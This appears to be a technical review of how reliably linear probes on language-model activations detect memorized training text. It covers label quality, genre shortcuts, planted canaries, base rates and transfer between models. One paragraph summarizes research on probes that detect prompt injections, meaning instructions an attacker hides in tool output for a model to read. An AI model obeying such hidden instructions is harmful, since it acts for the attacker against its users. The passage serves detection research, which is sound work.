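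The ratio removes continuations that are likely after almost any prompt, but not those that this particular prompt makes easy to guess. After "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25:", a model can work out the next entry, but that entry would rarely follow a random prompt, so the ratio is very high. One of the highest-scoring sequences in the paper has the same weakness, since its continuation is "South Atlantic Sea Zone" and the prompt already contains "Sea Zone". A matched comparison handles such cases better, provided the controls contain similar lists and repetitions, which raise the threshold.

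The two methods also treat near-copies differently. Tiwari and colleagues call it generalization when a model learns a completion from many similar texts. Cooper and colleagues count a near-copy of a training passage as part of the training data, so completing it is memorization. A sequence that occurs once in the corpus, surrounded by hundreds of slight variants, could therefore be a negative example under the first view and a positive example under the second. Neither view is wrong, but anyone labeling data for a probe has to choose one, and the choice matters most for templates.

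### Guessing and recalling inside the model

A probe might separate guessing from recall if the two leave different traces in a model's internal computation. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked for such traces in attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when processing the current one. Each layer has several attention heads that compute these weights in parallel, and for a 64-token passage each head produces a 64-by-64 grid. A phrase that repeats earlier text appears in the grid as a diagonal line. Dentan and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks, which are widely used to classify images, to sort passages by these grids.

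The passages came from the Pile, and the models were Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. A passage counted as memorized if it passed the 32-token continuation test. The classifiers first had to sort passages into the categories of Prashanth and colleagues:

- recitation, for memorized passages with more than five copies in the training data
- reconstruction, for repeating or counting patterns
- recollection, for the remaining memorized passages
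- non-memorized passages

Dentan and colleagues judged each scheme by the F1 score of its worst category. F1 combines the share of a category's passages that the classifier finds with the share of passages it assigns to the category that belong there. The worst category here was recollection, at 64.7%. The classifiers often mistook its passages for reconstruction or recitation.

They then tried 54 schemes and found that a simpler one, with three categories, worked best. "Guess" covers the repeating and counting patterns, plus passages whose continuation shares at least half of its wording with the prompt by either of two standard overlap measures. "Recall" covers all other memorized passages, and the third category is again non-memorized text. The lowest F1 score rose to 89.0%, and the scheme ranked first for all three model sizes.

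Sorting into three categories is easier than sorting into four, but that explains only part of the gain. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect sorting scores 100, the new scheme scores 83.6, the best four-category scheme 63.7 and the original one about 53. A three-category scheme with the original definition of reconstruction already reached 87.7% on the unadjusted score, so the broader definition of guessing contributed little. Most of the improvement came from no longer separating passages by their number of copies. Dentan and colleagues conclude that extra copies make memorization more likely without changing how the model's attention carries it out.

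The most useful layers for identifying a memorized passage also depended on whether it was guessed or recalled. In Pythia 12B, the lower layers mattered most for guessed passages, with a peak at layer 6. The last layers mattered most for recalled passages, and there the model mostly drew on the few tokens just before the current one. A probe that reads only one layer could therefore detect one kind well and the other poorly.

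This gives some support to Slonski's premise that different routes to the same confident output look different inside the model. However, the "guess" label is a property of the text, and repetition is visible in attention weights whether or not the model has seen the passage. The study includes no repetitive passages from outside the training data, so the classifier may be detecting only repetition. The 89.0% shows that the classifier can reproduce the categories, but some passages labelled "recall" may not have needed memorization. "Recall" is a leftover category, so it can still contain stock phrases that the model would have guessed without any overlap with the prompt.

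### When measurements of the same secret disagree

Planting a random secret, called a canary, in the training data avoids most of these doubts. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, used canaries containing 16 hexadecimal digits. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such strings, so a model has practically no chance of guessing the right one.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, on 20 text canaries until it reproduced all of them. They then trained it further on data without the canaries and measured whether its memory had changed. They did the same with 20 image canaries, including a version in which the model was trained too little to reproduce any.

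The "probes" in the title are measurements of the model's output, and none of them reads activations. One is the average loss over the first 20 tokens of the answer. Another is the average loss over the 13 tokens of the secret. The third is the share of canaries that the model reproduces exactly with greedy decoding. In three cases they gave conflicting results:

| Canaries and further training | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, secret | Exact reproduction |
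|---|---|---|---|
| Text canaries, then screen-navigation tasks | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | fell from 100% to 88% |
| Text canaries, then refusals of harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | stayed at 100% |
| Undertrained image canaries, then screen-navigation tasks | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | stayed at 0% |

In the top row, the damage was to the last token of the secret. The average over the first 20 tokens of the answer missed it because only the first 9 of the secret's 13 tokens fall in that window. In the middle row, about 99% of the change in the average came from the introductory words before the secret, and the model still had the secret perfectly memorized. In the bottom row, the model became slightly better at predicting the part of the secret inside the window, but it may just have become better at producing strings in that format. To settle such cases, Fan and colleagues recommend decoys, which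 are matched controls for a canary, such as a wrong secret in the same format.

This study is small, with three training runs per case. The changes are tiny, and Fan and colleagues picked the cases after seeing the results. The same patterns did not recur on two smaller models, although other disagreements appeared. But the problems in the top two rows follow from how averages work. An average misses damage to tokens it leaves out and can shift because of tokens that have nothing to do with the secret. Labeling passages for a probe by their average loss creates the same problems. A test of whether a model has memorized a phone number should measure all of the number's tokens and leave out the "My phone number is" before it.

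### What a sound label needs

A passage belongs in a probe's positive class if it was in the training data and the model gives it a higher probability than comparable text that was not. Being in the training data is far from enough, because models memorize only a small part of it, and stock phrases and predictable lists can have high probability without being memorized. Researchers must confirm membership by searching the corpus or planting the text in it, and they must compare the passage's probability with that of controls similar in length and kind.

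Even then, some positive labels will be wrong, and the share that are wrong depends on how much the model has memorized. In the Wikipedia experiment with 50-token continuations, a threshold with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would give about 27,400 positives per million training passages, of which up to 1,000, or under 4%, could be there by chance. If the model had memorized only one passage in a thousand from a collection, the same threshold would produce about as many false positives as true ones.

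Labeling passages as not memorized requires separate evidence. A training passage that falls below the threshold may still be memorized, because the test only limits false positives. Text with no copy or near-copy in the training data is a safer choice. Some of this text must be text that the model predicts with great confidence, because otherwise a probe can get a perfect score without detecting memorization.

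## Why a probe depends on the texts it was trained on

A probe can learn to detect something other than memorization even when every label is correct. If the memorized half of its training set comes mostly from a few genres, such as licences, scripture and famous speeches, the probe can get most of the labels right by recognizing the genre.

For example, suppose a training set has 1,000 memorized passages, 900 of them from famous genres, and 1,000 unmemorized passages, 50 of them from those genres. A classifier that labels passages from famous genres as memorized and all others as unmemorized is right on 900 of the memorized passages and 950 of the unmemorized ones, so its accuracy is 92.5%. If speeches are one of the famous genres, it would label every speech as memorized and be right only half the time on a set of speeches where half are memorized.

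Testing the probe on tokens from the same collection can't reveal this problem, because they have the same mix of genres as the training tokens. Slonski warns that the 99.9% accuracy may therefore not carry over to a harder case, such as distinguishing a poem the model has memorized from one it hasn't.

### Announcing a passage from the Bible

One way to look for a genre shortcut is to keep the text the same and change only the cue about its source. Slonski did this with speeches that Pythia 1B has not memorized, placing a short announcement or several other speeches before each one. The table gives the probe's average score on the first 20 usable tokens of the speech, from 0 (not memorized) to 100 (memorized). An ideal probe would score all of them near 0.

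| Text placed before the speech | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.9 | 14.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "Here is a random text" | 56.2 | 15.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Here is a text" | 63.8 | 30.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Here is a very famous speech" | 67.6 | 53.2 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 85.9 | 58.4 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Five unmemorized speeches | 44.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
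| Five memorized speeches | 87.5 | 76.4 | 52.0 | 25.1 |

In the early layers, a false announcement alone greatly raises the score. At layer 0, mentioning the Bible raises it from 53.9, which is close to undecided, to 85.9. The effect has nearly gone by layer 15, where the score is 2.2. A probe on a late layer therefore does much more than detect a label like "Bible".

Five memorized speeches have a stronger effect, and the score is still 25.1 at layer 15. Five unmemorized speeches of the same genre leave the score at 0, so genre alone can't explain this. Something about the recited text carries over into the activations for the next speech, but the scores typically drop to 0 after the first 20 tokens.

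Slonski also found that the model's predictions for the new speech stayed largely the same, even after five memorized speeches. Yet the probe's average score at layer 9 was 52, so in this situation it was detecting something other than recitation. An auditor could run into this with anthologies and pages of quotations, where a famous passage comes just before an ordinary one.

Context had less effect on passages that the model had memorized. Attributing a memorized speech to the wrong source left the layer-15 score at about 99. Placing the speech in the middle of an unrelated book lowered the score to 90, but it also made the model worse at predicting the speech, raising the average loss from 0.15 to 0.66. In these tests, misleading context was more likely to cause a false alarm than a miss.

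On web text, the probe made the same mistakes as the labelling neuron on calls to action ("Click here to...") and disclaimers. Calls to action made up 10.6% and disclaimers 7.4% of a hand-checked sample of 1,000 sequences that the probe had flagged despite a high loss. Slonski suspected that the very similar wording of these texts caused the mistakes.

### Testing on a text left out of training

A probe that has learned a few particular texts or their genre should do badly on a memorized text of another kind. Rupa and Andy tested for this. When they trained a probe on one memorized text and one control, it reached 100% accuracy on every model by learning the words, so they trained on several texts and tested on one the probe had never seen, a procedure called leave-one-out.

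Each memorized text has two paraphrases in a similar style that the model has not memorized. The MIT software licence, for example, begins "Permission is hereby granted". One paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions", and the other "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently". To get several examples from each text, Rupa and Andy put 24 different neutral openings before it and recorded the residual stream at the last token.

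At each layer, they trained a linear probe to separate memorized texts from their first paraphrases, using all the texts except one. They then tested the probe on the 24 versions of that text and the 24 versions of its paraphrase. They repeated this, leaving out each text in turn, and averaged the accuracy.

They then ran the same procedure on the first and second paraphrases and subtracted the result, which gives the memorization-specific gap:

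gap = accuracy(memorized vs paraphrase 1) − accuracy(paraphrase 1 vs paraphrase 2)

At the last layer of Pythia 70M, for example, the accuracies were 99.2% and 45.5%, a gap of 53.7 percentage points. The other two models in the table are GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model with 355 million parameters, and Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion.

| Model | Memorized texts | Average gap across layers | Largest gap at one layer |
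|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 8 | 34.7 points | 53.7 points |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | 19.1 points | 44.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 29.7 points | 47.1 points |

They also ran the test on Pythia 1B, the model Slonski used, and found an average gap of 27.4 points with seven texts.

The subtraction makes a large difference. In the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium, probes separated the two paraphrases with about 70% accuracy, and in Mistral 7B with about 80%. Without this baseline, a researcher could easily mistake 80% accuracy on unseen texts for a memorization signal, even though a probe can reach that accuracy without any memorized text.

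### What the gap can still contain

The baseline doesn't remove every difference in wording. Rupa and Andy made the paraphrases by replacing distinctive terms, so a probe might learn to tell an original text from an altered one. Comparing two altered texts wouldn't reveal this.

The untrained copy of Pythia 70M gives an idea of how large this effect is. Its gap averages 18.8 points, about three fifths of the trained model's 32.3 on the same seven texts.

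Rupa and Andy also tested 12 memorized and control continuations of a shared prefix, chosen to have a similar distribution of tokens. From layer 2 onwards, the probe's accuracy on Pythia 70M was between 64% and 73%, compared with 79% to 99% at the same layers in the main test. Wording probably accounts for a good part of the drop, but it may not account for all of it, because the two tests used different texts. Some signal remains, since guessing would give 50%.

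Another control used 19 legal passages that GPT-2 Medium has not memorized. A probe that had only learned to recognize legal language would flag nearly all of them. A probe on the input embeddings, before the first layer, flagged 93.9%, while one at layer 21 flagged 14.9%. The Bible announcement showed the same pattern with a different model and probe. Still, an error rate of 14.9% would be a serious problem for anyone auditing a collection of contracts.

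None of these controls rules out the model's confidence as an explanation. Rupa and Andy chose the texts for Pythia 70M so that the memorized ones had an average loss below 2 and the paraphrases an average loss above 3. A probe that detects confident predictions could do well on these texts. Comparing against the untrained copy doesn't rule this out, because that copy has no well-founded confidence for a probe to detect.

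One of their results fits this explanation. At several layers, including layer 21, the GPT-2 Medium probe flagged pieces of code that were meant to be unmemorized controls. Several of them had an average loss between 1.12 and 1.41, below the limit of 1.5 for memorized text in that model, so Rupa and Andy count the flags as correct detections. They may be right, but common code is also easy to predict, so a limit on the loss can't separate it from memorized code, and a probe for confidence would have flagged the same pieces.

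### What five or thirty texts can show

Four of the seven texts in the GPT-2 Medium test are software licences. When the MIT licence is left out, the probe still trains on three other licences, so this is not a very demanding test of whether it works on a new genre.

The remaining texts are more informative. One is "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler. At layer 21, a probe trained on the other six texts classified every version of it correctly. Accuracy was also 100% on the code and the web boilerplate, and 91.7% on the licences. A probe that had learned only legal style would be unlikely to classify mock Latin correctly, so the genre of the licences can't be the whole explanation.

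However, each of these perfect scores comes from a single text. Its 24 versions differ only in the neutral opening, so they are closer to one observation than to 24. If each text and its paraphrase count as one decision, guessing has a 1 in 128 chance of getting seven out of seven right, and a 1 in 32 chance of getting five out of five.

The uncertainty in the gap depends heavily on what one resamples. For GPT-2 Medium, Rupa and Andy report a 95% interval of 18.4 to 20.3 points when they resample the neutral openings, but the gap ranges from 9.5 to 25 points when they leave out one text at a time. The wider range is what matters to an auditor, who will have different texts.

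Small pools also make it easy to find a good layer by luck. In another test on Pythia 70M, Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels 200 times, took the best result from layers 2 to 6, and allowed the probe's two answers to be swapped. About one shuffle in twenty reached 92.9% accuracy or more, so a single high accuracy from so few texts is weak evidence. The average gaps in the table don't depend on picking the best layer.

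Pools of this size can show that several memorized texts share a signal, but they can't establish a probe's error rate on sermons, news articles or medical records.

The pool of 30 texts from the Pile is much less sensitive to any single text. Its largest gap is 41.3 points, and leaving out any one text keeps it between 36.2 and 45.9. But the larger pool adds little variety, because 28 of its texts come from GitHub and the other two from PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical papers.

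Taking the controls from the same parts of the Pile doesn't solve the genre problem either, because the GitHub part contains both licence notices and programmers' own functions. The baseline for this pool compares two groups of documents that the model predicts poorly, so it doesn't measure how easily a probe can separate boilerplate from ordinary code.

A larger and more varied set would need many more matched controls than a person can write. Slonski suggests having a strong language model write texts in the style of the memorized ones, or rewrite a memorized text repeatedly until it is a different text. This would balance the genres, but a probe might learn to recognize machine-written prose instead. Machine-written text is hard to include in the memorized class because little of it is famous, so the test set should at least contain unmemorized texts written by people.

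### Secrets planted by fine-tuning

Planting a text in a model's training data gives the most certain labels, but a probe trained on naturally memorized text may not work on planted text. Rupa and Andy planted a string in Pythia 70M by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small amount of new data, until the average loss on the string was below 0.3. They applied a probe trained on the naturally memorized texts, and its accuracy was 50% at every depth except one, where it was 52.1%.

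They also planted five secrets at once and ran the leave-one-out test on them. The probe recognized a new secret with at most 51.4% accuracy. It did better, with up to 68.3% accuracy, at separating decoys that the model had not memorized and that differed only in their last few tokens. The five secrets therefore had no shared signal that a linear probe could use.

*MemLens* (2025), by contrast, found the same pattern of token probabilities in samples planted by fine-tuning as in samples that were already in the training data. Its method follows the probabilities of number tokens from layer to layer while a model answers a question. The model settles on an answer in the early layers if the question was in its training data, and its confidence builds up more gradually if it wasn't.

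Both results could be true, because the methods measure different things. A model's answer might become fixed early for both planted and naturally memorized text, while the activations point in different directions, and a linear probe depends on the direction. Rupa and Andy's result also comes from one very small model and rapid fine-tuning, so it may not apply to secrets mixed into ordinary training data. Until someone tests that, good accuracy on planted secrets is weak evidence that a probe works on lyrics or licences, and vice versa.

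### Stopping and starting recitation in other kinds of text

The model may also handle different kinds of text differently. If it does, a probe trained on one kind could miss memorization in another, even with perfect labels and controls. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) looked for the parts of GPT-Neo 125M, a small model trained on the Pile, that control recitation, and tested them on several kinds of text.

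They began with Wikipedia passages that the model could continue verbatim for 50 tokens, and shortened each prompt until the model no longer followed the original. They then made two versions of the shortened prompt, one ending with the next token of the original and the other with the token the model predicted instead. For example, after "is a Polish weightlifter." the model returned to the memorized entry and predicted "He", but after "is a Polish weightlifter who" it generated a different continuation.

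Lasy and colleagues then looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between a model's components that are enough to produce a certain behaviour. They replaced the activations passing through a circuit in one version with those from the other. Putting activations from the departing version into the reciting one tests whether the circuit can stop a recitation, and the opposite replacement tests whether it can start one.

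The table gives the results for a circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, found using Wikipedia passages. Each number is the share of cases in which the model's top prediction was the next memorized token.

| | Wikipedia | GitHub | Enron emails | Common Crawl (web pages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting version | 97.4% | 77.6% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| Reciting version after replacement | 12.9% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
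| Departing version | 13.3% | 9.9% | 19.6% | 5.2% |
| Departing version after replacement | 68.9% | 50.0% | 51.5% | 47.4% |

Replacing these activations stopped recitation on all four kinds of text but only partly succeeded in starting it. The contrast was clearer with a smaller circuit of 14 connections, which stopped recitation about as well but, when used to start it, reached only 31% on GitHub, 23% on the emails and 24% on web pages.

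Lasy and colleagues conclude that what prevents recitation carries over between kinds of text, but what causes it depends more on the context. Their Wikipedia results make the second conclusion less clear-cut. Even on Wikipedia, where they found it, the larger circuit closed only 66% of the distance between the departing and reciting versions. It closed 59% on GitHub, 48% on the emails and 49% on web pages. The kind of text makes a difference, but causing recitation was already harder than preventing it on Wikipedia.

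Stopping recitation is also easier, because almost any damage to the right prediction is enough. On web pages, after the replacement in the 14-connection circuit, the model predicted the memorized token in 4.5% of cases and its own earlier alternative in 18%, so in most cases it predicted neither. Randomly chosen circuits had almost no effect, so the connections do matter. But the two versions of each prompt differ only in their last token, and a circuit that only passes this token on to later layers could stop recitation in any kind of text.

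Lasy and colleagues trained no probes, so applying their results to probes is an inference. If emails and encyclopedia entries trigger recitation in partly different ways, a probe trained on one might rely on activations that are missing in the other. Their study covers one small model and four kinds of text, all from the Pile, so it can't show how large that effect would be.

### Are probes better than text classifiers?

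Patel and Wang (2024) make the most favourable claim about how well memorization probes generalize, in *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering*. They trained probes to detect when a model reproduces memorized training data. They report that the probes did better than classifiers that only see the text "in a wide array of generalization settings", and needed fewer training examples and parameters.

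The same sentence could be memorized by one model and new to another. A text classifier gets the same input in both cases, so it can only learn which texts tend to be memorized. A probe uses the model's activations, so it can in principle detect the difference.

A probe whose accuracy fell from 99% to 80% on a new genre would still outperform a text classifier whose accuracy fell to 70%. That is a reason for an auditor to use the probe instead of the classifier, but it doesn't show that either is accurate enough on new material.

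*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies a different kind of probe, one that detects prompt injections. These are instructions that an attacker hides in material a model will read, such as a tool's output. Probes trained on the standard data partly learned the formatting of the examples. In applications included in the training data, they flagged a median of 92% of look-alikes that were not real attacks. Training on data designed to remove the reliance on formatting lowered this rate to 49%. In new applications, the rate fell from 69% to 21%.

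A simple classifier based on word frequencies also learned the formatting. It flagged 81% of look-alikes in familiar applications when trained on the standard data, but only 4% when trained on the new data. The probe had learned this shortcut from its training texts even though it had access to activations, and better training texts helped both methods.

The probe had a clear advantage when the threshold for raising an alarm was set without data from the new application. With a threshold from the training applications, the probe stopped 82% of successful attacks and the word-frequency classifier only 38%. With a threshold set using data from the new application, the classifier did better, stopping 87% to the probe's 74%. If memorization probes behave similarly, their advantage would be greatest for users who can't collect labelled examples of their own. They may not, because detecting an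 injected instruction is very different from detecting a recited passage.

### When memorized text is rare

Even if a probe's error rates stay the same, its usefulness also depends on how common memorized tokens are in the text. Half the tokens in Slonski's labelled set were memorized, but memorized tokens are much rarer in ordinary text. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) use a probe to decide where to suppress memorization, which they describe as "sparse, intermittent, and token-conditioned".

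Suppose a probe flags 99.9% of memorized tokens (its sensitivity) and leaves 99.9% of the others unflagged (its specificity). An auditor runs it on a million tokens, 1,000 of which are memorized. The probe flags 999 of the memorized tokens. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,000 others, which is another 999, so half of the flagged tokens are not memorized.

In general, if b is the share of tokens that are memorized, the share of alarms that are correct is

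correct alarms = (sensitivity · b) / [sensitivity · b + (1 − specificity) · (1 − b)]

With the same probe, the result changes a great deal with b:

| Share of tokens memorized | True alarms per million tokens | False alarms per million tokens | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 499,500 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

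The assumed rate of one in 1,000 is not extreme. Lasy and colleagues tested about 16 million Wikipedia passages from the Pile and found 4,047 that GPT-Neo 125M continued exactly for 50 tokens, or about one in 4,000. A probe that judged whole passages with 99.9% sensitivity and specificity would flag about 4,040 of these and 16,000 others, so only about a fifth of the passages it flagged would be memorized. Larger models memorize more, and a looser test would count more passages, so the proportion of memorized passages would be higher in many audits.

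The false-positive rate can also change with the genre, which matters more than any small loss of sensitivity. The GPT-2 Medium probe wrongly flagged 14.9% of 19 unmemorized legal passages. If that rate held for a large collection of contracts in which one passage in 1,000 was memorized, fewer than 1% of the passages the probe flagged would be memorized, even if it caught every memorized one.

Errors also add up when a probe is used as a filter. Patel and Wang propose rejecting completions that the probe flags and having the model generate new ones. If a filter rejected any completion with at least one flagged token, and the probe's errors were independent, a filter with a specificity of 99.9% per token would reject 18% of 200-token completions that contained nothing memorized. Requiring several flagged tokens in a row, as Slonski did for the labels, would remove most of these errors, but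 not those that cover a whole stock phrase.

An auditor can deal with false alarms more easily than someone running a live filter. In the example with one memorized token in 1,000, the probe flags about 2,000 of a million tokens, and half of those are memorized. The auditor can then check the flagged passages against the training corpus, if it is available, and compare their probabilities with those of matched controls. This removes false alarms, but it can't recover a memorized passage from a genre in which the probe raised no alarm.

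## Moving a probe to another model

A probe that works on new texts may still be useless on a new model. An auditor can either apply the existing probe unchanged to the new model's activations (direct transfer) or train a new probe by the same procedure (refitting).

Refitting a probe on the new model is safer than reusing the old one, but it needs new labels, and the best labels come from searching the model's training corpus. Anyone can search the corpora of Pythia and OLMo. The companies behind Llama and Mistral have not published theirs, so refitting is harder for those models and an auditor has more reason to reuse an existing probe.

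Rupa and Andy refitted their memorization probe on several models, but none of the transfer experiments described below moves a memorization probe from one model to another. Those experiments all concern other properties, such as truthfulness or harmful requests.

### Why "neuron 1857" names nothing elsewhere

The most obvious obstacle is the width of the residual stream. A probe on Pythia 1B has 2,048 weights, one for each number in the stream. Mistral 7B's stream has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has no weights for half of them. Pythia 410M's stream has only 1,024, so it has no coordinate 1668, which tracks certainty in Pythia 1B.

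Matching sizes wouldn't help, because the order of the neurons in an MLP is arbitrary. Leaving out a constant, the MLP computes

output = f(u₁·x + c₁)·v₁ + f(u₂·x + c₂)·v₂ + …

with one term per neuron. Here x is the layer's input, f is the nonlinear function, uᵢ and cᵢ are the incoming weights and constant of neuron i, and vᵢ is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream. Suppose someone swaps neurons 12 and 1857, moving each one's u, c and v along with it. The layer now adds up the same terms in a different order, so its output is the same for every text.

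Training starts from random parameters, and nothing in it ties a particular job to a particular position. Two models could compute the same function with the memorization neuron at position 1857 in one and position 12 in the other. The second model might also spread the job over several neurons. Slonski's labelling neuron is at position 1857 in Pythia 1B, so an auditor who looked up neuron 1857 in another model would find an arbitrary neuron.

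### The same information in different coordinates

The residual stream has even more freedom than the MLP. Take a toy model with a two-number residual stream and a probe with weights w = (1, 0) and no constant, where a positive score means "memorized". A memorized token with activations (2, 0) scores 2, and an unmemorized one with activations (−2, 0) scores −2.

Now suppose a second model holds the same information, rotated by 90 degrees. The two tokens are at (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the old probe gives both a score of 0. The second model still has the information, but its later layers use the second coordinate where the first model's layers use the first. Rotating the probe to (0, 1) gives scores of 2 and −2 again.

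In a real model, one could rotate the residual stream without changing the output by adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, although the normalization steps between layers complicate the details. There is therefore no reason to expect separately trained models to end up with the same orientation.

A turn of angle θ changes the memorized token's score to 2·cos θ. The score is still 1.73 at 30 degrees, but it falls to 0 at 90 degrees and to −2 at 180 degrees, where the probe gets every answer wrong.

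Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried direct transfer between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose sizes match, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. The probes predicted either which option a model would choose in a multiple-choice quiz or which option was correct. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

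Probes of this kind averaged 96.6% on the model they were trained on, but 48.0% when moved between Llama and Mistral. Individual results after the move ranged from 19.6% to 69.5%. The lowest result suggests that the probe's direction was partly reversed in the new model.

### Labels belong to one model

Even with a perfect mapping between two models' activation spaces, the first model's labels may be wrong for the second, because whether a passage is memorized depends on the model as well as the passage. Pythia can't have memorized a novel published after the Pile was compiled, but a newer model may have. Larger models also memorize more of the same training data.

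Rupa and Andy therefore screened their texts separately for each model. The BSD software licence barely qualified for Pythia 70M, with an average loss of 1.99 against a limit of 2. They excluded a Wikipedia passage about the Python language because its loss was 3.75.

Factual knowledge also varies between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, put 4,000 factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and recorded which questions each model failed in all six attempts. Agreement between the models on which questions they failed, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.56 and 0.65, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The passages that models memorize may well vary as much or more, but this experiment tested only facts.

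A good probe for one model can look inaccurate if it is scored against labels from another. Suppose model A has memorized 100 of the 200 passages in a test set, and model B has memorized 60 of those 100 and 5 of the rest. A perfect probe for model B would agree with A's labels on 60 + 95 = 155 of the 200 passages, so its accuracy would appear to be 77.5%.

Differences between tokenizers also make Slonski's labels harder to reuse, because each label belongs to a single token. If another model keeps "giraffe" as one token where Pythia splits it into two, the numbering of the tokens after it shifts by one. Anyone reusing the labels would have to match them by character position. The continuation test changes too, because 32 tokens cover more text with one tokenizer than with another.

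### The strongest layer moves

A probe reads one layer, and the best layer in one model may be a poor choice in another. Rupa and Andy tested the same seven texts on four sizes of Pythia. The table shows where they found the largest memorization-specific gap, which is the probe's accuracy minus the paraphrase baseline.

| Model | Layers | Layer with the largest gap | Share of network depth | Average gap across layers |
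|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 32.3 points |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 11 | 0.92 | 27.8 points |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 9 | 0.38 | 33.4 points |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 11 | 0.69 | 27.4 points |

The largest gap in Pythia 70M is two thirds of the way up. The same relative depth in Pythia 410M is layer 16, but the largest gap there is at layer 9. GPT-2 Medium and Mistral 7B, each tested on its own set of texts, peaked at layer 21 of 24 and layer 11 of 32, respectively.

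Some of this movement in the peak layer is probably noise, because each peak is the highest of several estimates from a handful of texts. In Pythia 70M, the peak was at layer 4 with seven texts, at layer 6 with eight, and at layer 3 with the 30 texts from the Pile. The averages across layers are much steadier. All four models seem to carry the signal, but researchers have to find the strongest layer again for each model and perhaps for each collection of texts.

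### Training a new probe

Refitting avoids all of these obstacles, because the new probe learns the new model's coordinates from labels made for that model. But it takes a lot of work, since repeating Slonski's procedure would mean sorting texts by hand for the new model, searching its neurons again and running hundreds of millions of tokens through it.

Rupa and Andy used a much smaller procedure and found a positive average gap in every model they tried, from Pythia 70M to Mistral 7B. In the four Pythia models, the gap was between 5.1 and 8.2 standard deviations above the result with shuffled labels. This is good evidence that a refitted probe can detect a signal in several architectures. It is less clear how much of that signal is memorization in models other than Pythia 70M, because that is the only model whose result they compared with an untrained copy.

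In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) refitted a similar search for neurons to two models. One was a GPT-2 model they trained from scratch, and the other was a pretrained LLaMA 3.2 model they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Using tasks designed to distinguish memorization from generalization, they found separate groups of neurons for the two behaviours in both models. Changing those neurons' activations pushed the model towards one behaviour or the other.

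In this study, the search worked in both models, but the positions it found in GPT-2 identify nothing in LLaMA, for the reason given above. The researchers also chose the tasks and trained the models on them. Rupa and Andy's planted secrets suggest that memories created this way may look different inside a model from lyrics or licences picked up in ordinary training.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on as few as one to ten labelled positive examples to detect spam on Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers on Llama 3.3 70B. With so few positives, using every available negative (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) instead of keeping the two classes equal raised AUROC for the five best types of probe by an average of 4.5 points on spam and 5.5 on dishonesty. Larger models also tended to need fewer positives.

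This would suit memorization, where negative examples are easy to find. Any text newer than the model will do, as long as it doesn't quote older text. However, spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and ten memorized passages would probably come from two or three genres, so the probe could learn to recognize the genre instead of memorization.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra positive examples. Doubling the set this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but expanding it tenfold or more made the probes worse. This method can't be used for verbatim memorization, because a newly written variant of a memorized passage is not itself memorized.

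### Translating one model's activations into another's

If refitting is too expensive, one can try to translate between the two sets of coordinates. The usual tool is an affine map, which multiplies one model's activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. To use model A's probe on model B, the map has to run from B back to A:

h_A ≈ M·h_B + c

To find M and c, one runs the same texts through both models and minimizes the prediction error. This requires no labels. Putting the right-hand side into the probe's formula gives

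w·h_A + b ≈ w·(M·h_B + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_B + (w·c + b)

When a probe moves from A to B, its new weights are Mᵀw, where M is the map from B to A and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying w by the map from A to B instead can give badly wrong results.

For example, suppose B stores A's first coordinate at ten times the scale and leaves the second unchanged. A's probe is w = (1, −1), and two tokens have activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) in A, so they score 2 and −2. In B, their activations are (30, 1) and (10, 3). The reverse map divides the first coordinate by ten, so the correct new probe is (0.1, −1), which again gives 2 and −2. The forward map would give the probe (10, −1), which would score the tokens 299 and 97 and put both in the same class.

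Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma on 12,800 neutral texts, made up of Wikipedia sentences and their first halves. They then moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment from each model to the other two. The AUROC of the target model's own probe exceeds 50% by some margin, and the transferred probes kept between 81% and 91% of that margin. For example, if the target model's own probe has an AUROC of 97%, the transferred one has about 88% to 93%.

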